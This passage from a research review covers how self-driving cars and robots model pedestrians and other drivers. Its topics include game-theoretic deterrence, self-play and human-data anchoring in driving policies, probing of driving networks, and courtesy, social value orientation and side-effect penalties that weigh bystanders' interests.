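If she knew p, the car's best policy would be to stop slightly more than half the time, because she would then always wait and the car would average about 1 point. But after one encounter she has seen the car either stop or not stop, with about equal probability. If it didn't stop, she crosses next time, and the car averages −4. Its expected score in the second encounter is therefore −1.5 points. Karabag and colleagues prove that the loss from such misjudgements is at most proportional to 1/√k after k encounters, and that it shrinks as the car becomes more predictable. One encounter is enough to learn the policy of a car that always does the same thing.

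They tested this with 24 people, who drove a simulated car towards a T-junction and earned points according to the same table. Each driver met two automated cars 15 times each. The cars' stopping probabilities ranged from 10 to 90 percent, and before every encounter the driver estimated how likely that car was to stop.

The estimates started near 50 percent and, on average, moved towards the true value for most of the cars. They moved fastest for the cars that stopped 10 or 90 percent of the time. With fully informed drivers, the car that stopped 60 percent of the time should have done best. In practice it scored worse than the cars that stopped 75 or 90 percent of the time, and below the zero that a car that always stops would score.

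When the drivers faced cars that rarely stopped, they also stopped more often than their own experience justified. Karabag and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards stopping. Both roads had yield signs, so the drivers may have been following ordinary driving habits. That would be modest evidence that habits persist even when people earn points for dropping them.

These were drivers in a simulator, not pedestrians, but the results are still a problem for Sequential Chicken, which relies on people knowing about a threat that the car seldom carries out. If a car refuses to yield 1 time in 100, 86 percent of people will have seen it yield every time after 15 encounters, and most of them would reasonably conclude that it always does.

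### What a threat would require

In the crossing example, a walker who steps out saves 4 seconds. To deter her, the refusal rate multiplied by what a refusal costs her must come to more than that:

refusal rate × loss > 4 seconds

If the threat is a collision that a pedestrian would give up 1,000 seconds to avoid, the car must refuse to yield more than 0.4 percent of the time. If the threat is a scare that she would give up only 10 seconds to avoid, the car must refuse more than 40 percent of the time. The refusals have to be real in both cases, because people would eventually see through a bluff.

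The threat of a collision would do little harm only if everyone were paying attention. Suppose 1 walker in 100 steps out without looking, and the car deliberately does not yield 0.5 percent of the time. The car would then hit someone in 1 encounter out of 20,000. A fleet with 100,000 such encounters a day would hit five people a day, and the threat could not have deterred them because they weren't looking.

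Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical, warn that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated killing, and look for milder penalties. An earlier paper, *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), fitted Sequential Chicken to a board game and suggested horns and water jets. The review also proposes driving close enough to make people uncomfortable, drawing on the anthropologist Edward Hall's estimate that people regard the space within about 1.2 metres as personal.

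Camara and Fox point out that almost no civilian machines have been designed to harm the public, and that the legal status of small harms is unclear. They recall the criticism Facebook received in 2014 for showing some users sad news as an experiment.

Scaring pedestrians would also frighten people who aren't trying to save time, because the car cannot tell whether someone stepped out to save 4 seconds or because she is confused, partially sighted or a young child. For the tactic to work, the car would have to frighten people in at least two out of five encounters, which is hard to justify to save its passengers a few seconds.

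Edging forward at a crawl is easier to justify, as long as the car can still stop, because it signals people to step aside without harming those who don't. According to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*, two British law reform bodies, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, asked whether self-driving cars should ever "edge through" pedestrians, mount the pavement or break the speed limit. Their consultation received 178 responses. On the busiest streets, a traffic light would remove the need for any of this, since it gives the car a turn that people already accept.

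### Whether people exploit cautious vehicles

The example researchers cite most often is an automated minibus that ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Camara and colleagues wrote in 2018 that once local people learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did so "simply for fun", making commuters late for work.

Camara and colleagues took this from a then-unpublished study that shared several authors with their own paper. It appeared in 2019 as Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues' *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, an analysis of 22 hours of video. Its abstract lists the effect of road infrastructure first among the results. Later papers cite the study with growing confidence, and by 2026 Soni and Fox were citing it for the statement that pedestrians "quickly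 learn" to push in front. Although video can show passers-by stepping out, it is hard to tell from it whether the same people did so more often as the weeks went by.

In Oslo, too, some road users took advantage of automated shuttles' defensive driving. But the shuttles failed to give way in 26 to 50 percent of interactions at pedestrian crossings.

Other evidence counts against exploitation. People consistently made way for the delivery robots in Seoul, and Vassallo and colleagues' volunteers often let a robot go first when they could have passed ahead of it. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, many of them in busy cities, which would have been impossible if pedestrians had held them up at every crossing. The prediction that cars in city centres would make no progress at all has not come true where robotaxis operate today. People could well be stepping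 out a little more often in front of cars they recognise, but this would be hard to detect from total mileage.

### Blocking a machine on purpose

Some people stop a machine on purpose. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. In a Japanese shopping mall, groups of children repeatedly blocked a robot's path, and some hit or kicked it. In response, roboticists programmed the robot to predict when this was likely and to head towards adults.

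The always-yield argument does not describe these people well. Millard-Ball's pedestrian wants to cross the road, and the car's delay is a side effect. The harasser and the children want to hold up the machine, so they have no reason to move on once it has yielded.

Threats would also fail here. Suppose a harasser values trapping a passenger for ten minutes as much as 600 seconds of his own time. A 10-second scare would not deter him even if the car delivered it every time, and the car would have to carry out a threat to hit him in more than 60 percent of cases, which no acceptable driving policy could include.

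A passenger in a stopped car may have few ways to respond to an attack and may depend on the company to move the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes how two vandals attacked an immobilised Waymo in San Francisco one night in May 2026, with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windscreen. Barmann does not report what had stopped the car, so the case is not clear evidence that the vandals exploited its caution.

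A car could let its passengers sound the horn, or let trained staff drive it away when the path behind it is clear. Otherwise, it is up to the police to deter attacks. They classified the attack on Watson's car as malicious mischief, and Barmann reports that they could not seek a warrant for the car's video unless Waymo pressed charges. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism after four incidents involving Waymo cars.

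## People as part of a learning system's training environment

The planners described so far contain a model of people that someone wrote by hand or fitted to data. A policy trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) can work without such a model, but its assumptions about people then come from whoever or whatever represented them during training.

### People as part of the dynamics

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world by transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that situation s turns into s′ if the machine takes action a. When a person is nearby, the outcome also depends on her action a_H, which she takes with probability π_H(a_H | s). An independent learner, which learns as if it were the only one acting, works with the average over everything she might do:

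P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, a_H) × π_H(a_H | s), summed over a_H

The pedestrian no longer appears on the left-hand side of the equation. For this learner, her stopping when a car approaches is the same sort of regularity as a tyre slipping on ice. Because her habits affect the probabilities, the policy can respond to her and even take advantage of her, but the method doesn't require it to estimate what she wants.

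Rahmani and colleagues call methods that treat other road users as part of the environment "single-agent". They point out that these methods have the advantage of training a policy under the conditions a real car faces, where it cannot observe other drivers' intentions and has to act on what its sensors detect.

The average is stable only if π_H stays the same, and π_H changes if the other side is learning too. Suppose a car and a walker in the crossing example both start by acting at random. Going has an expected loss of 500 seconds and yielding a loss of 4 seconds, so both learn to yield. Once one side goes less than 0.4 percent of the time, going becomes the better choice for the other, which starts to go more often. The side that learned caution faster ends up waiting every time. The rules of the crossing favour neither side, so who goes first depends on how training happened to unfold.

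### Training that anticipates other learners

One alternative is to keep the person's behaviour, π_H, as a separate part of the model. If people start behaving differently, engineers can update that part without retraining the part that predicts how the car moves.

Another is to account for the other side's learning. Let θ_R and θ_H stand for the adjustable numbers in the machine's policy and the person's, and V_R and V_H for the total reward each can expect. An independent learner changes θ_R to increase

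V_R(θ_R, θ_H)

as if θ_H were fixed. A learner that anticipates the other's next step changes θ_R to increase

V_R(θ_R, θ_H + η × ∂V_H/∂θ_H)

where η is the size of the step. Since that step depends on θ_R, the machine now has a reason to influence what the other side learns. At the crossing, a car that goes more often makes yielding more attractive to the walker, so the anticipating car may keep going even while this still causes collisions. In a simulator that costs nothing. With real people it would be the threat that Camara and Fox rejected as unethical.

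### The crossing example with simulated walkers

If the simulated walkers always yield, the car is never penalized for going in training, so the policy learns always to go. As with the static model, a larger collision penalty would not change this. If 1 real walker in 100 does not yield, this policy has an expected loss of 10 seconds per crossing, compared with 4 for a policy that always yields.

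Adding walkers who do not yield helps only if their proportion exceeds the break-even rate of 1 in 250. The designer who sets that proportion is forecasting how people will behave, even though the finished policy contains no explicit forecast.

A better simulator could also show which walkers are looking at their phones. If those were exactly the ones who do not yield, the policy could learn to stop for them and drive past everyone else, losing an average of only 0.04 seconds per crossing. But training would have to include such walkers, and the real car's cameras would have to detect the phones.

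### The Overcooked study

In self-play, a policy trains with copies of itself, so designers don't have to build the other players, and those players improve as the policy does. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and chess, which are zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. A machine that expects perfect play is not hurt by an opponent's mistakes, but it can be hurt by a teammate's. In their competitive example, the machine chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it chooses a move worth 8 points if the human also plays perfectly, but it gets 1 if she does not.

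They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it, and both score 20 points for each soup. They used five kitchen layouts, including a cramped room where players easily bump into each other and a ring-shaped one where they have to agree on which way to go around.

For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in two and trained a network on each half to imitate human play. One network served as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human in tests. They then compared three main kinds of agent:

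- one trained by self-play
- one trained with a population of other learning agents
- one trained with the imitation of a human, whose choices the researchers treated "as part of the dynamics".

The agent trained with a human model was thus an independent learner too. It differed from the self-play agent mainly in its partner. (It also began its training in self-play and moved gradually to the human model.)

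In simulation, the self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners like themselves and much worse with the human stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did far better with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01).

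The gap was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people adapted to the agents. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with anyone who went the other way until that person gave way. A score that counts only soups misses some of the effort people put into adapting.

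A human model did not always help. Another agent, a planner, searched for the best actions given a model of its partner. It did well when given the exact model it would be playing with, but got stuck in loops when given the other imitation network.

Carroll and colleagues also raise a simpler possible explanation for the result. The imitation network plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it may just prepare an agent for more situations. They think this is unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent should have had the same advantage and still did badly. That argument is only moderately convincing, since agents that all learn the same game together may not be very varied.

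Later studies tried to give agents more varied training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately varied conventions beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Even varied partners may not reflect what a particular person wants. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a human cook collected only tomatoes, but an agent trained with a diverse population kept adding onions, which made the soups worthless.

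The cooks in these studies were the agent's teammates and shared its score, so an agent that got in a person's way lowered its own reward. A car that makes a pedestrian wait loses no reward unless its designers add a penalty.

### Self-play on the road

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of self-play for driving, run in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any human data. It then set new records on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

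That average comes from traffic made up of the policy's own copies, so it doesn't measure how well the policy would drive among drivers that aren't copies of it. The benchmarks are better evidence of that. Gigaflow also gave every simulated driver different reward weights, which made some far more careful than others, so their behavior varied more than in ordinary self-play.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a smaller version of this approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. In 63 tests, they sent one car along a main road and another out of a side road with a give-way line, timed to collide if neither slowed. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the tests. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its yielding changed in only one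 test.

Sisask and colleagues trained a driving policy through self-play, and cars running copies of it have a workable way of deciding who goes first. A human driver on the main road would expect a car on the side road to wait, but under this policy the side-road car goes first more often than not. The researchers had not rewarded the cars for giving way at the line, and self-play alone did not produce that rule. In tests with other simulated traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake when another car was approaching, and both cars braked and then stayed still. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

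Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that their self-play policies overfit to the partners they trained with. The policies were almost never at fault in a collision with copies of themselves. Among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high, and it did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training.

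The overall scores for 1,000 interactive scenes, on a scale from 0 to 100, suggest a more cautious reading. The researchers also tested a rule-based planner that assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity.

| Planner | Among self-play traffic | Among rule-based traffic | Among replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.53 | 46.69 | 38.81 |
| Constant-velocity planner | 29.06 | 23.99 | 20.60 |

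The self-play policy's score falls by 22 percent in rule-based traffic and by 35 percent in replayed traffic. But the score of the constant-velocity planner, which had no training partners to overfit to, also falls, by 17 and 29 percent. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from these kinds of traffic being harder for both planners. The self-play policy remains well ahead in all three kinds of traffic. The rise in collisions is stronger evidence of overfitting than the drop in score, though harder traffic may explain part of that too.

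Self-play may also add little when the other traffic is already varied. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learner in a simulator with versions trained alongside up to ten other vehicles running the same policy. On average across six tests, self-play gave no consistent advantage, even though the self-play versions received twice as many training updates.

### Simulated people who ignore the machine

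Researchers who train robots in simulated crowds often program the pedestrians to follow a fixed rule, such as reciprocal avoidance. The robot is called "visible" if the researchers set the pedestrians to avoid it and "invisible" if they set them to avoid only each other.

A robot that walkers can see can learn to leave the avoiding to them. Under reciprocal avoidance, a walker who meets a robot that does not swerve soon does nearly all of the avoiding, so a policy rewarded for speed can learn to drive straight at people. Good results with a visible robot are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave around inattentive people. An invisible robot has to do all the avoiding, which prepares it for someone looking at a phone. But it never experiences people making room for it, so it may learn to wait or take long detours in a crowd that would have let it through, and testing it this way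 shows little about whether it can use cooperation.

In the Tartu simulator, pedestrians crossed the road along precomputed paths and never reacted to the cars. The driving policy received no label identifying pedestrians, because the team's real perception system does not distinguish them from vehicles. Sisask and colleagues tested the car 64 times with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, and it stopped in 39 percent of the tests. When the pedestrian walked across instead, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14 percent of tests, drove across in front of her in 15 percent and passed behind her in 71 percent.

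Passing behind someone is a sensible response if she moves like an object on a fixed path. But a real pedestrian may stop or step back when a car heads for the space behind her, and this policy's training would not have prepared it for that.

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) replaces scripted pedestrians with ones that learn. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians start from random behaviour and train together, each type with its own way of moving and its own rewards. Pedestrians lose reward for being in the road, which leads them to wait at the kerb and sometimes jaywalk. A car's penalty for a collision doubles if it hits a pedestrian. No road user can observe another's reward weights, so each has to cope with a range of possible partners.

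Chang and colleagues compared the simulated traffic with recordings of real traffic. The simulation scored 0.631 for realism over 10,000 scenes, while Gigaflow, which used scripted pedestrians, scored 0.619 in the same test. When they gave all three types of agent the same rewards and ways of moving, the score fell to 0.604. Training with all three types also produced a better driving policy than training with cars alone, especially in scenes with many interactions.

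The gain in realism over Gigaflow is small, but the drop to 0.604 is good evidence that pedestrians should not be modelled as small cars. The learned pedestrians' behaviour still depends partly on what engineers chose to reward. If the rewards leave out confusion, distraction or a dropped toy, the cars will rarely encounter the behaviour these cause.

### Keeping policies close to human driving

Another approach is to add a little human driving to self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training minimised

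usual self-play loss + λ × D

where λ sets how much the anchor counts and D measures how far the policy is from it. For each situation o the policy meets,

D = Σ τ(a | o) × ln( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ), summed over actions a

Here τ is the anchor's probability of an action and π is the policy's. If the anchor yields 90 percent of the time in some situation, a policy that yields 80 percent of the time has a D of 0.04. If the policy yields only 10 percent of the time, D is 1.8, and at 1 percent it is 3.8. The policy can depart somewhat from human habits to gain reward, but the penalty becomes very large if it abandons something people usually do.

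The anchor makes the policy more humanlike, and because every other driver is a copy of that policy, the traffic it trains in becomes more humanlike too.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies among replayed human traffic. The policy trained with ordinary self-play was at fault in a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7 percent, and adding three hours reduced it to 0.6 percent. The anchored policy's collisions were also less severe: 2 percent involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with about 23 percent of the ordinary policy's.

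Some of the improvement comes from driving more slowly. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, so ordinary self-play policies learn to finish quickly. They took an average of 38 steps, while the anchored ones took 64. But the car left the road more often with the 30-minute anchor, in 1.4 percent of scenes rather than 0.6 percent.

An alternative was to train policies directly among the replayed traffic, which never reacts. Each method did best with the kind of partner it had trained with. In replayed traffic, the policies trained there were at fault in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes, better than the anchored self-play policies. Among copies of themselves, they were at fault in 0.8 to 1.2 percent, while the anchored policy trained on 30 minutes of data collided in only 0.2 percent of scenes among its own copies.

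Thirty minutes is only about 200 of the dataset's nine-second scenes. That may be enough to show ordinary habits such as following distance, but it would probably include no example of an event that happens in 1 encounter in 1,000. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues also acknowledge that replayed and rule-based drivers are only proxies for people, so the results may not carry over to real roads.

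*SPACeR* (2025) used a much larger model of human driving as its anchor, mainly on the argument that a policy that only maximises reward may become unpredictable to people, who then cannot coordinate with it safely. The same argument applies to the smaller model.

### Looking inside learned driving policies

A policy that was not trained to forecast may still do so internally. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues looked for such forecasts in three networks: one trained to imitate recorded driving, one trained by reinforcement learning in self-play, and SMART, which predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

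Researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained one probe to predict which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Another probe predicted the car's own future position.

The first probe also gives a direction in the network's activity for each square. Jeon and colleagues added one of these directions to the network's representation of a nearby vehicle to alter the internal prediction, then checked whether the car's plan changed. In some cases they moved the predicted vehicle into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction.

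| Network | Plan changed after a conflict was added | Plan changed after an error was corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Self-play | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

This is reasonable evidence that the networks use information about where other vehicles will be, because the researchers altered the prediction and observed the effect on the plan, rather than just finding a correlation between the two. The exact rates are less informative. Jeon and colleagues show the effect of random alterations in a few examples but give no rate for them, so it is unclear how often any disturbance of that size would have changed the plan. They also used a probe to read the plan from the network, rather than observing a manoeuvre the car carried out.

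Their other results suggest that the networks use this information poorly. Before collisions, the networks' internal signal for the vehicle they were about to hit became strong only in the last second, which is usually too late. When the researchers removed all other vehicles from the scene, the imitation and self-play policies left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. The policies may have been using other cars partly as clues to where the road went.

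None of this establishes that the networks represent other drivers as agents. A network that treated nearby cars as boulders rolling along fixed paths would also change its plan if a boulder were moved into its way. A more telling experiment would instead alter the car's internal plan and check whether the predicted path of the other vehicle changes. If the network then predicted that the other car would brake, it would at least be representing a driver who responds. To test whether it represents goals, researchers could block that driver's usual route and see whether the network predicts a detour to the same destination. Pedestrians would need separate tests, since Jeon and colleagues probed only predictions about vehicles.

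## Giving weight to what bystanders want

If researchers found that a driving network represents other drivers' goals, that would help explain how the network predicts those drivers, but it would not show that the car gives their goals any weight. The merging car in the leader-follower work, for example, used its estimate of the other driver's reward only to predict that she would brake.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that better models of people make this problem worse. Cars that forecast people's paths and kept clear of them were timid, so their objectives did little harm even though they ignored everyone else. Once cars could predict how people would respond to them, they achieved the same objectives more effectively by cutting drivers off and inching into intersections to go first.

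In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), the philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished harmful acts that remove "an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents" (quoted in *Nonresponsible Killers*, 2018) from those that benefit from the victim's presence, and suggested that the second kind is harder to justify. This distinction helps to compare the models. A planner that treats people as obstacles only ever treats a person as being in the way. A leader-follower planner can also make use of people. In most merges it still treats the driver as being in the way, since an empty lane would be even better for the car. But the car in Sadigh's study that scored points for slowing a driver down could score them only if she was there.

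Quinn's broader principle is that deliberately involving someone in a plan that harms them needs a stronger justification than harming them as a side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that a jury summons deliberately harms someone in this way, by restricting their liberty, but is not wrong. Quinn replies that the principle applies only where the person already has a right not to be treated that way. McMahan thinks this reply creates other problems, but it suits traffic, where right of way often determines what each person is entitled to, so making a driver brake is harder to justify when she has priority.

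### A weight on the walker's time

The simplest remedy is to add the walker's delay to the car's costs. Suppose the walker in the crossing example always stops if the car goes. The planner now minimises

cost = car's delay + w × walker's delay

where w is the weight on the walker's time. Yielding costs the car 4 seconds and the walker nothing. Going costs the car nothing and the walker her delay. The car therefore yields when

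w × walker's delay > 4 seconds

An ordinary walker loses 4 seconds by stopping, so the car yields to her only if w is above 1. Suppose a wheelchair user loses 12 seconds, because she has to brake, get moving again and line up with the dropped kerb. The car then yields to her if w is above one third. Giving everyone's time the same weight gives her priority whenever stopping delays her more, so wheelchair users don't need a special weight.

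The weight also makes the car more careful when it is unsure whether the walker will stop. If w is one half and also applies to the walker's loss in a collision, the car yields to an ordinary walker once her chance of stepping out exceeds about 1 in 750, compared with 1 in 250 when the planner counted only the car's losses.

But the car still needs a good model of the person. If w is one half and the planner assumes that the wheelchair user loses 4 seconds like anyone else, it calculates a weighted loss of 2 seconds and the car drives on. With the correct figure of 12 seconds, the weighted loss is 6 seconds and the car yields. The method in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) could produce this error. Its learning agent values what happens to others by projecting its own rewards onto them, which works only if they would gain and lose roughly what it would in their place. A car that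 used this method would estimate the wheelchair user's loss at 4 seconds, because that is what the car would lose by waiting at the kerb.

### Courtesy terms

Sun and colleagues developed the courtesy term that Dragan's group at Berkeley proposed in place of a selfish cost. The car minimises

cost = own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − what it would have been otherwise)

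The courtesy cost counts only the inconvenience the car causes the other driver. If it counted the driver's whole cost, as the crossing formula does, the car would also be penalized for inconvenience it had not caused, such as a red light, and might become too cautious. The courtesy cost never falls below zero, so the car gets no reward for helping. Sun and colleagues justify this with research showing that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

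A courteous car tries not to leave other drivers worse off than they would otherwise be, but it is difficult to decide what "otherwise" means. Sun and colleagues tried three baselines, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help the other driver, or carries on as it was. The choice makes no difference in many situations, but it mattered in a simulation where a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of the automated car. The courteous car slowed down when the baseline was an absent or helpful car, because going first would have left the driver worse off. When the baseline was a car that kept its speed, the courteous car went first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway.

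At the crossing, this third baseline defeats the purpose of the courtesy term. If the car is already approaching fast enough that the walker would wait, the term is zero when the car goes, and no value of λ will make it yield. A car could keep the term at zero by always approaching fast.

With suitable baselines, the term worked as intended in simulation. As λ rose, a merging car left a larger gap, until the driver behind no longer had to brake. When that driver was going slightly faster, the car merged behind instead. A car turning left waited in the intersection for an oncoming driver, whereas the selfish version forced that driver to brake.

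In one scene, courtesy to one driver harmed another. The automated car was stuck behind an obstruction and had to use the oncoming lane to get past. Another car was approaching in that lane, and the driver of a third vehicle, behind the automated car, also wanted to pull out. With a large enough λ, the automated car backed up to block the third vehicle until the oncoming driver had passed. Its objective gave weight only to the oncoming driver, so delaying the driver behind carried no penalty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to everybody on a busy road is much harder.

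They also tested whether people drive this way. They took 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian highway, fitted cost functions with and without a courtesy term to 100 of them, and used both to reproduce the other 53. The version with courtesy came closer to the real paths and left larger gaps for the driver behind. Since those 53 lane changes were not used in the fitting, this is fair evidence that the term helps to predict drivers. It is weaker evidence that drivers are courteous, because adding the term also cut the fitted weight on keeping to the speed limit about a hundredfold and raised the weight on smooth acceleration about as much. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gentler merging comes from concern for others.

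### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a measure of how much people care about others' outcomes, called social value orientation. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces the idea to 1968, and its expression as an angle to 1973. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving:

utility = cos φ × (reward to self) + sin φ × (reward to other)

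At φ = 0°, a driver cares only about their own reward, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about the other's. At −45°, the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

The choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so w in the crossing example equals tan φ. The car yields to an ordinary walker if φ is above 45° and to the wheelchair user if φ is above about 18°. Psychologists usually classify people as prosocial rather than individualistic above 22.45°, where w is about 0.41. A car just above that threshold would let the wheelchair user go first but not the ordinary walker.

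Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict what other drivers will do. They forecast the cars' paths in 92 merges from recorded highway traffic. Their baseline forecast assumed that each driver treated the others as moving obstacles. Modeling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers reduced the squared error in position by 5 percent. Giving each driver the fixed angle that fitted best reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 percent.

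The angle improves the forecasts, but it may not measure how much a driver cares about others. In one merge, the estimate for the driver behind started as selfish, became more prosocial when the driver dropped back, and returned to selfish when the gap closed a few seconds later. People's values don't change that fast, and a driver who slowed down for some other reason would have received the same score.

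Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable for the automated car itself. They also say that the angle could be a "user input", or could change with the situation, for instance becoming more competitive during a merge. A car set to −45° would delay itself by nearly 4 seconds to delay the walker by 4.

Other papers restrict the range of angles. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) includes the pedestrian's objective in the car's reward and considers only angles from 0° to 90°, so that the car will yield where necessary. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) adds a courtesy term and limits the angle to 45°. Very large angles are also a problem, because at 90° the car gives its passengers no weight. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based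 Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) states that neither extreme is best when automated and human-driven cars share the road.

A car and a walker can give weight to each other's time and still not settle who goes first. Suppose both value the other's time at twice their own. Each would rather wait than make the other wait. But if one is certain to wait, the other should go, because otherwise both lose time. The crossing therefore still has two equilibria, one where the car goes first and one where the walker does, and they can get stuck offering each other the road.

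### Side-effect penalties that count other people

Researchers in AI safety reached a similar problem from another direction. A robot told to fetch something may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to put the vase in its objective. One response is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

reward = task reward − β × (change from a baseline)

In several versions of this penalty, change is measured by what the robot itself can still do afterwards. A broken vase counts because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, point out that this ignores what everyone else can still do. For example, a robot that leaves with the only key to a room can still get in, but it has locked everyone else out.

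Their agent instead receives

reward = α₁ × (own reward) + α₂ × (expected future reward of others)

An agent can give weight to what bystanders want without knowing who they are. It needs a set of possible value functions, which give the future reward a bystander could expect from each situation, and a probability for each function.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where two agents share one key and each have to build a box in a locked factory. Only the first agent learns, and the other follows fixed rules. The rewards are negative because every step subtracts a point.

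| Weight on the other agent (α₂, with α₁ = 1) | What the first agent does | Own reward | Other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so even a tiny weight on the other's reward is enough to make the first agent return it. Real machines may often be able to keep out of people's way with just as little loss. A delivery robot, for example, loses almost nothing by waiting beside a doorway instead of in it. Above a weight of 1, the total reward stays the same and the agents swap places, much as the car and an ordinary walker do at the crossing.

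Giving weight to one person can again hurt another. In a second example, agents lose a point for every step they take to an exit, and the shortest path runs through a neighbour's garden. With a weight of 1 on the neighbour, the learning agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

Besides setting weights, a designer has to decide how to combine several people's interests. In a third example, an agent has to leave a doll somewhere for others to play with. An agent that maximises the others' average reward puts the doll near most of them, while one that maximises the reward of whoever is worst off puts it nearer the most distant agent. An agent penalised only for making others worse off leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would harm someone.

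Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has limitations. They do not say how a robot would acquire realistic value functions for the people around it. Different people's rewards may be on different scales, which makes any weight hard to interpret. Measuring effects in seconds partly avoids this problem, but there is no obvious way to weigh a passenger's time against a pedestrian's fright. A designer could also make α₂ negative, which would make the agent try to harm people.

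### Empowerment

Each of these remedies requires an estimate of what other people want. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's own actions determine which future states come about, requires only a model of what people can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, calculate it as

empowerment = I(actions over the next H steps ; state after H steps)

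I is mutual information, the number of bits that a person's actions reveal about where things end up. If she chooses at random among four moves and each reliably takes her somewhere different, her empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot blocks the way so that all four leave her in the same place, it is zero. (The original definition, from 2005, takes the highest value over all the ways she could choose her actions.)

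*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used this idea in simulation to train a robot to disturb people as little as possible. The robot maps the free space around each person, estimates the person's empowerment from the map, and receives that estimate as a reward. It therefore gives people weight without predicting their goals, while the merging car does the opposite. But because the robot values all options alike, it treats blocking a path nobody wants as being just as bad as blocking the way to someone's front door.

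### When an assistant takes options from a bystander

Yang and colleagues ask what happens when a machine maximises empowerment, or anything else, for its user alone. They measure the effect on others as

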